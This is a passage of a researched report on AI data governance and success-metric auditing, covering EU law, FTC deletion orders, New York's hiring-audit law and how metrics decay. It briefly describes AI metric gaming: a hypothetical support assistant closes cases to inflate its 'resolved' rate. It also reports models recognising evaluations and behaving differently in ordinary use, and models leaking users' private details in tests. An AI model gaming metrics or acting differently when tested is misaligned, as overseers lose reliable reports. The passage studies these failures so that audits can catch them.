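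Another amendment could matter more in the clinic example. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. These records can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. If the software company received the clinic's messages in such a form, the GDPR might not restrict what it did with them. The clinic would still need a legal ground for handing them over. But people's accounts of their lives often contain enough detail to identify them without a name.

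A third change would further relax purpose limitation for research, which already receives favourable treatment. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that later texts replaced, would have treated reuse for scientific research, including research in industry, as compatible without the five-factor test. The October position keeps a common definition of scientific research with some exemptions. The more strictly the final law defines scientific research, the harder it will be for a company to present model training as research.

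### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Its "high-risk" category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 10 sets the rules for the data behind them, and it combines the two conditions of integrity in a single list. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the version in force since 27 July 2026. Providers, meaning the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, must follow data governance practices that cover eight matters, including these three:

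- **Point (b)** covers where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting them.
- **Point (d)** covers the provider's assumptions, especially about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent".
- **Point (e)** covers whether the necessary data are available, sufficient in quantity and suitable.

If the invented hospital's model counted as high-risk, its provider would have to record under point (b) that the hospital created the bills to get paid. Under point (d), it would have to record that it was treating next year's bill as a measure of medical need. Guerdan and colleagues found that designers often take this measurement step without noticing. Once the assumption is written down, a colleague can ask whether it holds for patients who are ill but uninsured. A similar note for Robodebt would have had to include the assumption that people earn their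 annual pay in equal fortnightly amounts.

The provider has to state the assumption but doesn't necessarily have to prove it. Article 10 also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose", which the provider specifies. If the provider describes its product as a tool for predicting medical costs, bills are an excellent source of data, and the mismatch appears only when a hospital uses the predictions to assign nurses. Article 10 is about data, while Annex IV covers documentation of the metrics.

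Nobody yet knows how authorities will enforce these duties. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the original date was August 2027, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, the enforcement record has to come from privacy and consumer law.

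### Orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, mostly acts against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly, and it also enforces a law on children's data. Since 2019 it has used these powers to make companies delete models and algorithms as well as the data used to build them.

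| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It collected Facebook users' data by deception to profile voters | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts | Face recognition models trained on users' photos |
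| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its diet app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The children's data and algorithms built on them |
| Ring, 2023 | It let staff view private home videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | It used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards against false matches | Customers' images and algorithms developed from them |

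Deletion takes away the algorithm a company built from the data, which a fine may not do. WW paid $1.5 million, which a large company could regard as the price of a useful dataset if it were allowed to keep the resulting algorithm. Deletion also avoids the difficulty of working out how much one person's photos contributed to a model.

The Rite Aid case is the closest to a ruling on both appropriate data use and whether a system does what its designers intended. The pharmacy chain's face recognition system was supposed to identify known shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid loaded it with poor-quality images, did not test its accuracy before using it, and received thousands of false matches, which were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Staff followed or confronted customers who had done nothing wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on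 using face recognition for surveillance. The agency treated both the failure to check the system and the company's use of customers' images as part of the harm.

These orders are weaker evidence of how well the remedy works. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and the other four companies settled, so no court had to decide in a contested trial how far the FTC's power extends. Deletion is also hard to verify from outside, and the orders concerned specialised models that were fairly cheap to replace. Deleting a large language model over a small part of its training data would cost a developer far more, giving it a strong reason to fight the order.

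The FTC's powers also leave a gap that purpose limitation is meant to fill. A company does not deceive customers if it openly tells them it will reuse their data for something unrelated. However, the agency warned in 2024 that quietly changing the terms for data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

### European decisions and appeals

European authorities can impose larger fines and also order deletion. According to Opinion 28/2024, an authority may require a developer to erase an unlawfully developed model if milder measures would not be enough. But the best-known decisions have had a mixed record in court.

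In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI. The authority found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not properly informed people. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. According to press reports, a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

In 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adults in the EU unless they objected. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop it. The court refused in May 2025, before the training began. After a preliminary examination, it concluded that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and had no equally effective but less intrusive way to reach its aim. The ruling was interim, and another court could decide differently after a full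 hearing. But it shows that developers can already use legitimate interest to train models on personal data without Article 88 bis. Industry wants that position written into law, and critics fear that this would make it harder for courts to depart from it later.

Regulators' wins have not always led to compliance. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of face images from the web and sold a search tool to police forces. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in France, then added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had obeyed. Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because the company's clients were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did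 apply and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

There are too few decisions to calculate a meaningful success rate. Regulators also choose their cases, and companies that change their plans after a warning leave little public record. The decisions suggest that disputes over a developer's legal basis for using data take years, a long time compared with how long a model stays in use.

### Assistants that share too much

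Most of these cases concern the data that went into a model. An assistant can also hold information with the user's full agreement and then pass it to the wrong person. If someone tells an assistant about a miscarriage while asking for medical advice, the assistant may later need to mention it in a message to a doctor but should leave it out of a message to a landlord.

*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests this ability using contextual integrity. The researchers created fictional users with more than 100 personal details each and asked models to carry out tasks for them. Each detail was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Leading models inappropriately revealed up to 69% of the details. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. It leaked different details in response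 to identical prompts, so a single test without leaks was little evidence that it would protect the data.

Asking the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Models that leaked less also did their tasks worse. A developer that measured success only by leaks would therefore favour an assistant that leaves necessary facts out of a letter to a doctor, while one that measured only task completion would favour an assistant that tells the landlord private facts. The users were invented and later models may do better, so these rates don't show how often assistants reveal real users' private information.

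### Sensitive data for checking a metric

Rules that limit data use can also prevent people from finding a proxy gap. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients with the same score only because they had the patients' medical records and knew their race. A hospital that had deleted or never collected this information could not have made the comparison.

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about race, health, religion and several other sensitive matters, with exceptions. The original AI Act added a narrow exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendments deleted that paragraph and created Article 4a instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out the conditions. A provider may use sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and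 it must:

1. show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
2. limit reuse and apply up-to-date security and privacy protection;
3. control and document who has access;
4. keep the data from other parties;
5. delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first; and
6. record why it needed them.

The new article also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It doesn't require this wider group to look for bias. Lawmakers disagreed about how broad the permission should be. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records an earlier version that required the processing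 to be only "necessary" for the wider group. The EU's data protection authorities recommended the stricter test in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text adopted it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weakened or complicated safeguards.

The strict test need not prevent a good check, because an audit can often use a sample. Suppose the hospital wants to compare the number of chronic conditions in two groups of patients with similar scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

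$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the number of conditions. The difference at the automatic referral threshold in the American study was one condition. If $\sigma$ were 3, the hospital would need about 141 patients from each group, far fewer than its 40,000. Half the difference would require about 564. Small minorities may not have that many patients near the threshold, so for them the hospital may need everyone's data and still be unable to reach a firm answer.

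Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, are a doubtful substitute here because they can reproduce only the patterns that their makers captured from real data. If the original records did not link ethnicity to illness and spending, the synthetic ones can't show that equally ill groups have different bills, so someone has to examine real records first.

Article 4a fits less well with checks that continue over time. A proxy can begin to fail after launch, when managers start to pursue it, so a hospital would want to repeat the comparison every year. If it corrects a bias and deletes the data, it will have to justify the need and collect the data again. The hospital could plausibly argue that ongoing detection remains necessary, but no court has yet tested that interpretation.

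The ban on access by other parties protects patients from the kind of sale the clinic considered, but it also makes it difficult for a provider to give independent researchers the records they would need to repeat the work of Obermeyer and colleagues. As a compromise, the researchers could write the analysis, and the provider could run it on its own computers and return only the totals. The researchers would then have to trust the provider, which is the organisation they are checking, to use the right records and report the result accurately.

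## Rules and audits for success metrics

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to write down what their data are supposed to measure. Other rules cover the metrics organisations use to judge their systems. They differ in who must provide information about these metrics and who checks it, and most leave the checking to the organisation itself.

### What the rules ask

The most detailed requirements are in Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists what providers of high-risk systems will have to keep in their technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a provider to state the system's intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for" and why its performance metrics are appropriate. The file must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, accuracy for particular groups and a plan for monitoring the system once people use it.

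A regulator comparing these entries could spot a bad proxy. Suppose the hypothetical hospital had bought its model from a supplier. The supplier would state the purpose as finding patients who need extra care, but would also have to say that it designed the model to predict next year's bill. The entry on metrics is less useful by itself. Mean squared error is a common way to score predictions of a bill, so the supplier could defend it without considering whether the model should predict bills at all. The file would also omit the figure that the hospital's board watches each quarter, because the hospital chose that metric, not the supplier.

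Providers keep the file for regulators and do not have to publish it. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, providers also check their own systems for compliance, but an outside body must assess many medical devices that use AI.

Australian government agencies face a firmer rule on choosing metrics. *Statement 12*, part of the government's technical standard for AI, warns that relying on a single metric "could lead to false confidence". Agencies must select several complementary metrics, identify the limits of each and document the trade-offs between them. The standard says only that they "should" reconsider the metrics as the system develops (Criterion 42) and verify that the metrics correctly reflect errors, failures and successes (Criterion 43). The compulsory steps therefore come at the start, although many proxies work at launch and fail later. The standard's list of possible metrics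 also includes daily active users and session length, but a long session with a benefits chatbot may only mean that the claimant can't get an answer.

NIST, the American standards agency, puts more emphasis on repeated checks, but its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary (Winters and Fergusson, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, 2023). In *Measure*, the part of the framework's playbook that deals with metrics, NIST asks organisations to document any risks that they will not or cannot measure. That record could be especially useful because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation reduces the attributes that a metric omits. Ankura's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces two further instructions, which are to regularly reassess whether metrics are appropriate and to involve independent assessors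 or internal experts who did not build the system. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

American federal agencies do have binding rules. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces two memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), one under President Biden and one under President Trump. Both set minimum practices that agencies must follow before they use AI. The current memo, M-25-21, applies them to "high-impact AI", which includes AI that affects patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The invented hospital's model would probably count if a federal agency ran the hospital.

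The agency would have to test the model before use by simulating the real-world outcomes it expected. This test could expose the billing proxy only if the agency chose health as the outcome. If it simulated next year's spending, it would repeat the mistake. The agency must also write an impact assessment. FairNow, a company that sells compliance software, says the assessment includes the system's purpose, the quality of its data, a schedule for reassessment and an independent review. Agencies can waive the requirements, but JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they must disclose each waiver publicly.

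| Text | Who has to comply | Who sees the answer | Who tests the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Regulators, on request | Usually the provider |
| Statement 12 | Australian government agencies | The agency and its stakeholders | The agency, with later checks only recommended |
| NIST framework | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Whoever the organisation chooses | Independent assessors or internal experts, if the organisation follows it |
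| Memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | The agency and OMB, while the public sees waivers | The agency, with an independent review |

### Steps in a metric audit

A metric audit checks whether a success metric still tracks the goal it stands for. None of these texts explains how to do one, but evidence from models, platforms and hospitals suggests six steps.

1. Write down the goal and whose goal it is. A company may want lower costs while its customers want their problems solved, and a metric can track one of these without the other.
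2. List the metrics at every layer, from the training reward and the target variable to the figures managers watch and the targets that decide staff bonuses. A sound model can still do harm if the people running it earn their bonuses on a poor measure.
3. Compare the main metric with an outcome that neither the system nor its managers control, and do this separately for different groups of people. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records in this way. Coston's test of discriminant validity offers a statistical version for some cases.
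4. Repeat the comparison once people or training have had time to push the metric up, since the first comparison can't show what the pressure will do.
5. Choose guardrail metrics and decide in advance which results will stop the rollout. Managers who wait to see the results first have a reason to explain away a bad one.
6. Give the metric an expiry date, after which nobody may use it for decisions unless a new comparison supports it.

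Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed metric before launch, which means the designers imagine how people could cheat it. They can then change the metric or attach conditions to the reward. He warns against closing every loophole by dictating how people work. For example, a school that measures teachers' hours in the classroom discourages them from preparing lessons. If it responds by also requiring fixed hours of preparation, teachers can no longer decide what would help their pupils most.

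### A support assistant that closes more cases

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The company counts a case as "resolved" if the assistant closes it without passing it to staff. It trains a new version to raise the share of resolved cases, which goes from 60% to 75%.

An auditor then checks how many of those customers came back within two weeks with the same problem. The share has risen from 10% to 24%. The proportion of all cases with a lasting resolution is therefore

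$$0.60\times(1-0.10)=0.54$$

for the old version and

$$0.75\times(1-0.24)=0.57$$

for the new one. The company's metric improved by 15 percentage points, but lasting resolutions improved by only 3.

Whether the new version is better depends on what happens to the other cases. Suppose they go straight to staff, who fix 90% of them at the first attempt and also help customers who return after the assistant fails to fix their problem.

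| Per 10,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as resolved by the assistant | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Customer came back with the same problem | 600 | 1,800 |
| Lasting resolutions by the assistant | 5,400 | 5,700 |
| Sent straight to staff | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Fixed by staff at the first attempt | 3,600 | 2,250 |
| All problems fixed at the first attempt | 9,000 | 7,950 |
| Cases for staff, including customers who came back | 4,600 | 4,300 |

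The company saves its staff 300 cases, not the 1,500 that its metric suggests, and 1,050 more customers fail to get their problem fixed the first time. A manager who wants lower costs might keep the new version even though a customer would prefer the old one, so the audit has to begin by recording whose goal it is testing. Even the more careful measure, lasting resolutions, rises while customers as a whole get worse service, because it leaves out the cases that staff used to handle well.

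The overall figure can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 customers write in their first language and 2,000 don't. The rate of lasting resolutions could rise from 55% to 60% in the first group and fall from 50% to 45% in the second, and the overall rate would still rise from 54% to 57%. The second group's rate might fall, for example, because the assistant has learned to close a conversation when a customer's reply is hard to understand.

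With 10,000 cases for each version, the 3-point gain is probably real, since the margin of error is about 1.4 points. A small company with 500 cases for each would have a margin of about 6 points, so it couldn't tell whether lasting resolutions had gone up or down. The 15-point rise in the original metric would still be clear, so the company would have firm evidence that the proxy had improved but almost none about the goal. It should also assign customers to the two versions at random, because a faulty batch of products could raise repeat contacts in any month, whichever version was in use.

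As a guardrail, the company could require that no more than 12% of resolved cases come back, and withdraw any version that stays above that limit for two weeks. The new version would fail this test. But if managers' bonuses depended on passing, managers could make the contact form harder to find. Fewer customers would return, so the figure would improve without any change in the assistant's answers. Looking for ways to game the metric before launch (pre-gaming) should catch this trick.

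The auditor therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on customers getting in touch. Payment records can show whether a refund arrived. For other problems, the auditor could phone 400 randomly chosen customers whose cases the assistant had closed and ask whether the problem was fixed. If most of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The company could let the metric expire after six months, or sooner if it retrained the assistant or changed the bonus scheme.

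### Hiring audits in New York

Governments have more experience with compulsory audits for bias than with audits of success metrics. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

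The auditor calculates an "impact ratio". If a tool puts forward 45% of women and 50% of men, the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues prefer the term "disparate impact audit", because the audits cover only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. The audits also don't test whether the tool finds people who would do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless to the employer, but its impact ratios would tend to be close to 1, which would look excellent.

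Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found at least one audit that came close to this. The auditor had no suitable records, so it made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law allows such "test data" if there are too few real records. The researchers collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data, and another 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used.

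Real records could mislead too. The law lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. The audit also compares how many people in each group score above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same median, but the second group's scores are 20% less spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If an employer interviews only people above a score that 5% of the first group reach, 2% of the second group will qualify, and the impact ratio for interviews will be 0.4.

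Missing information caused the widest uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all $x$ applicants with missing information belonged to one group. If the tool selected $s$ of that group's $n$ known applicants, the true selection rate must lie between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

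For example, a tool selects 90 of 200 women and half of the men, and the employer doesn't know the sex of 50 more applicants. The reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, but if all 50 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The difference is so large that the audits can't establish whether most of the tools discriminate. Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

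Some companies nevertheless claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which data on most applicants' race or sex were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

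### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, while an industry report found that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The law may also have changed what employers do without producing audits, since Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some of them stopped using such tools. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people chose between them without the tools.

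In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

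The city mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The number of complaints was therefore a poor measure of compliance. Many applicants would also have had no reason to complain because they didn't know a tool had rejected them.

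The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that produced a fifth of the audit reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues, so their firm has an interest in stricter enforcement. Their summary agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

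Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports. These changes would make the audits easier to find and compare, but readers still could not learn from them whether a tool selects good employees, because the law does not require audits to check this.

### Audits of procedures

An audit can also examine how an organisation makes decisions instead of testing a particular system. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through such an audit (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022). The company had published principles for the ethical use of AI in November 2020 and hired an outside firm to check whether its staff followed them. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents but did not test any AI model.

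The audit had some useful effects. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew the auditors were coming. The auditors asked staff to explain how and why they had built each system, rather than giving them a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit worked best when staff and auditors argued about how to measure a property such as fairness. A metric audit would benefit from the same kind of conversation.

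But preparing for an audit can become a goal in itself. One employee had to remind the team that the purpose was to do the right thing, not to satisfy the auditors. The company also had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to suggest which projects to examine. When the auditors asked about the data behind a system bought from a supplier, staff could not answer because the supplier had not let them see the data.

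Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any system behaved better after the audit, and they say that this type of audit can't verify a system's effects over time. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded the lead author's doctoral studentship. The study is good evidence about the difficulties of running an audit in a large company, but it can't show that the audit helped patients.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing serious risks from its recommender systems. They might well ask about a ranking metric, but the Act doesn't require a platform to show that its metric tracks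 what users want or what is good for them. A platform could document the risks of its feed carefully and still rank posts by a score like Facebook's "meaningful social interactions".

The Act's rules on data access may do more to reveal a proxy gap. They let approved researchers request internal data from these platforms to study serious risks, and the researchers could use it to compare engagement with an outcome they choose.

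The audits due from 2028 under Illinois's SB 315 raise the same question. If auditors compare a developer's conduct with its own safety policy, they may confirm that the developer ran every test it promised. They would examine the choice of metric only if they could also ask whether passing those tests means the system is safe.

### Metrics for oversight wear out too

Audits also produce metrics, and companies can learn to do well on them. Gasser and colleagues make this argument in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), where they compare AI evaluations with the emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated on. Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. AI developers could do something similar on purpose, but some models can already recognise an evaluation without being designed to, and may behave differently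 in ordinary use.

Gasser and colleagues want regulators to check their own measures for signs of decay. These include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, a shrinking spread between the best systems, test questions that turn up in training data, and scores that rise while real-world results don't. They recommend that people with different incentives carry out the evaluations and that independent reviewers regularly examine the metrics. They would also attach a sunset clause to every major evaluation framework, so that a benchmark expires unless someone confirms that it still works. A one-year clause would have forced someone to re-examine SWE-bench Verified in 2025, before OpenAI's audit found how many of its problems were faulty.

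The essay overstates the case when it calls the decay of measures inevitable. If a measure's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, for example, better scores keep predicting better results however hard anyone optimises for them. A measure may also last for years if nobody can optimise against it. The support company's phone survey could be one such measure, provided that staff don't know which customers the auditor will call. The essay's claim that models adapt to a test while they are taking it is also wrong in most cases, because the developer uses the results to train the next version. This gives evaluators time to change the questions.

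A sunset clause also has drawbacks. A company could let a metric expire just as it began to show bad results, and switching to a new metric makes it hard to see whether performance has improved over several years. Both problems would be smaller if organisations had to report the old and new metrics side by side for a period.

Gasser and colleagues also argue for several metrics instead of a single combined score, which can hide a decline in one area behind a gain in another. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky had earlier recommended a range of metrics in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), together with outside audits, qualitative accounts and the involvement of the people a system affects most. In the support example, someone who read 50 of the newly "resolved" conversations might have found the problem before the auditor did.

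Adding metrics helps most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each of $k$ metrics equals the goal plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$. The error in their average has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

If the goal and each error have variance 1 and are independent and normal, a score of 3 on one metric predicts a goal value of 1.5, as in the earlier example. An average score of 3 on four metrics with unrelated errors predicts 2.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it predicts about 1.8, and adding more metrics of the same kind could never raise the prediction above 2. Four customer surveys that all reward flattery therefore add much less information than one survey and a record of refunds. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects to get a broader picture of learning. The extra tests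 don't help if pupils cheat on all of them, and they take more time away from teaching.

He also considers keeping a metric secret or choosing its weights at random afterwards. Both make gaming harder, but people may think it unfair to be judged by rules they can't see, and they tend to work out a secret metric by noticing who gets rewarded. An organisation could instead publish the goal and the method but keep the sample secret, as in the phone survey.

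These proposals don't settle who has the power to change a bad metric. Jacobs argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that choosing a measure is a way of governing. When the support company defines "resolved", it decides whose problems count as solved, even if an engineer makes the choice quickly. Declaring the finished system "fair" or "ready" is also a governing decision. Jacobs warns that a system that meets a narrow definition of fairness can make inequality worse, because the "fair" label makes unequal results look acceptable. The New York vendor that presented its audit as proof of unbiased screening shows how this can happen.

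If Jacobs is right, an organisation should record who chose each metric and who can overrule that choice. At Facebook, an audit could have supported Anna Stepanov's proposal to correct the ranking metric, but Zuckerberg would still have made the decision.

### Costs, secrets and thresholds

The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although it involved no technical tests. Mökander and Floridi cite an official estimate that certifying a single system under the AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or 10–14% of the cost of development. Critics consider this estimate too low. Sums of this size could deter a small company from building a useful product.

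A metric audit can take much less work if the organisation already holds the outcome data. The support company has records of repeat contacts, and 400 ten-minute phone calls would take about 67 hours. A hospital that had to collect new medical measurements would have far more work to do. Manheim suggests matching the effort to the importance of the metric and the chance that people will manipulate it, and accepts that a convenient measure is sometimes good enough. A month-long audit of the metric for a tool that suggests emoji, for example, would make little sense.

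Companies also object that audits would reveal trade secrets. This objection is stronger against inspecting code and training data than against comparing outcomes, because an auditor can test the support assistant without seeing the model, using a list of closed cases and a record of what happened next. A buyer whose supplier won't share its training data could still write access to the scores into the contract. However, the records may contain personal data, and a company may not want its rivals to learn how often its product fails. It could give the full results to a regulator and publish only a summary, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to read the results more carefully than New York's regulator did.

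Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A provider could fill in every line of Annex IV with text its lawyers reused from another product, and a regulator with thousands of files might not notice. Open questions work better than checklists when a skilled auditor asks them face to face, but the answers are hard to compare across companies. Comparing the success metric with an independent outcome leaves less room for empty answers, because the result can be unfavorable to the company.

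Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that regulators and buyers want clear thresholds, but would prefer rules about who takes part in a review and what counts as evidence of harm, rather than a fixed number. Such rules would adapt better when a metric fails, but companies would have less idea of how to comply and regulators would have less to enforce. New York's law, by contrast, requires exact numbers but attaches no consequence to them, so a ratio of 0.3 is as lawful as a ratio of 1.

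A threshold can become a target. Manheim cites the legal limit on airline crews' working hours, which airlines came to treat as a target. One compromise is to make a bad number trigger an investigation instead of a penalty. An employer with an impact ratio below 0.8, or a company whose main metric had risen much faster than an independent outcome, would have to explain why and let an auditor investigate further. Companies would still have a reason to barely meet the threshold, so it too would need an expiry date.
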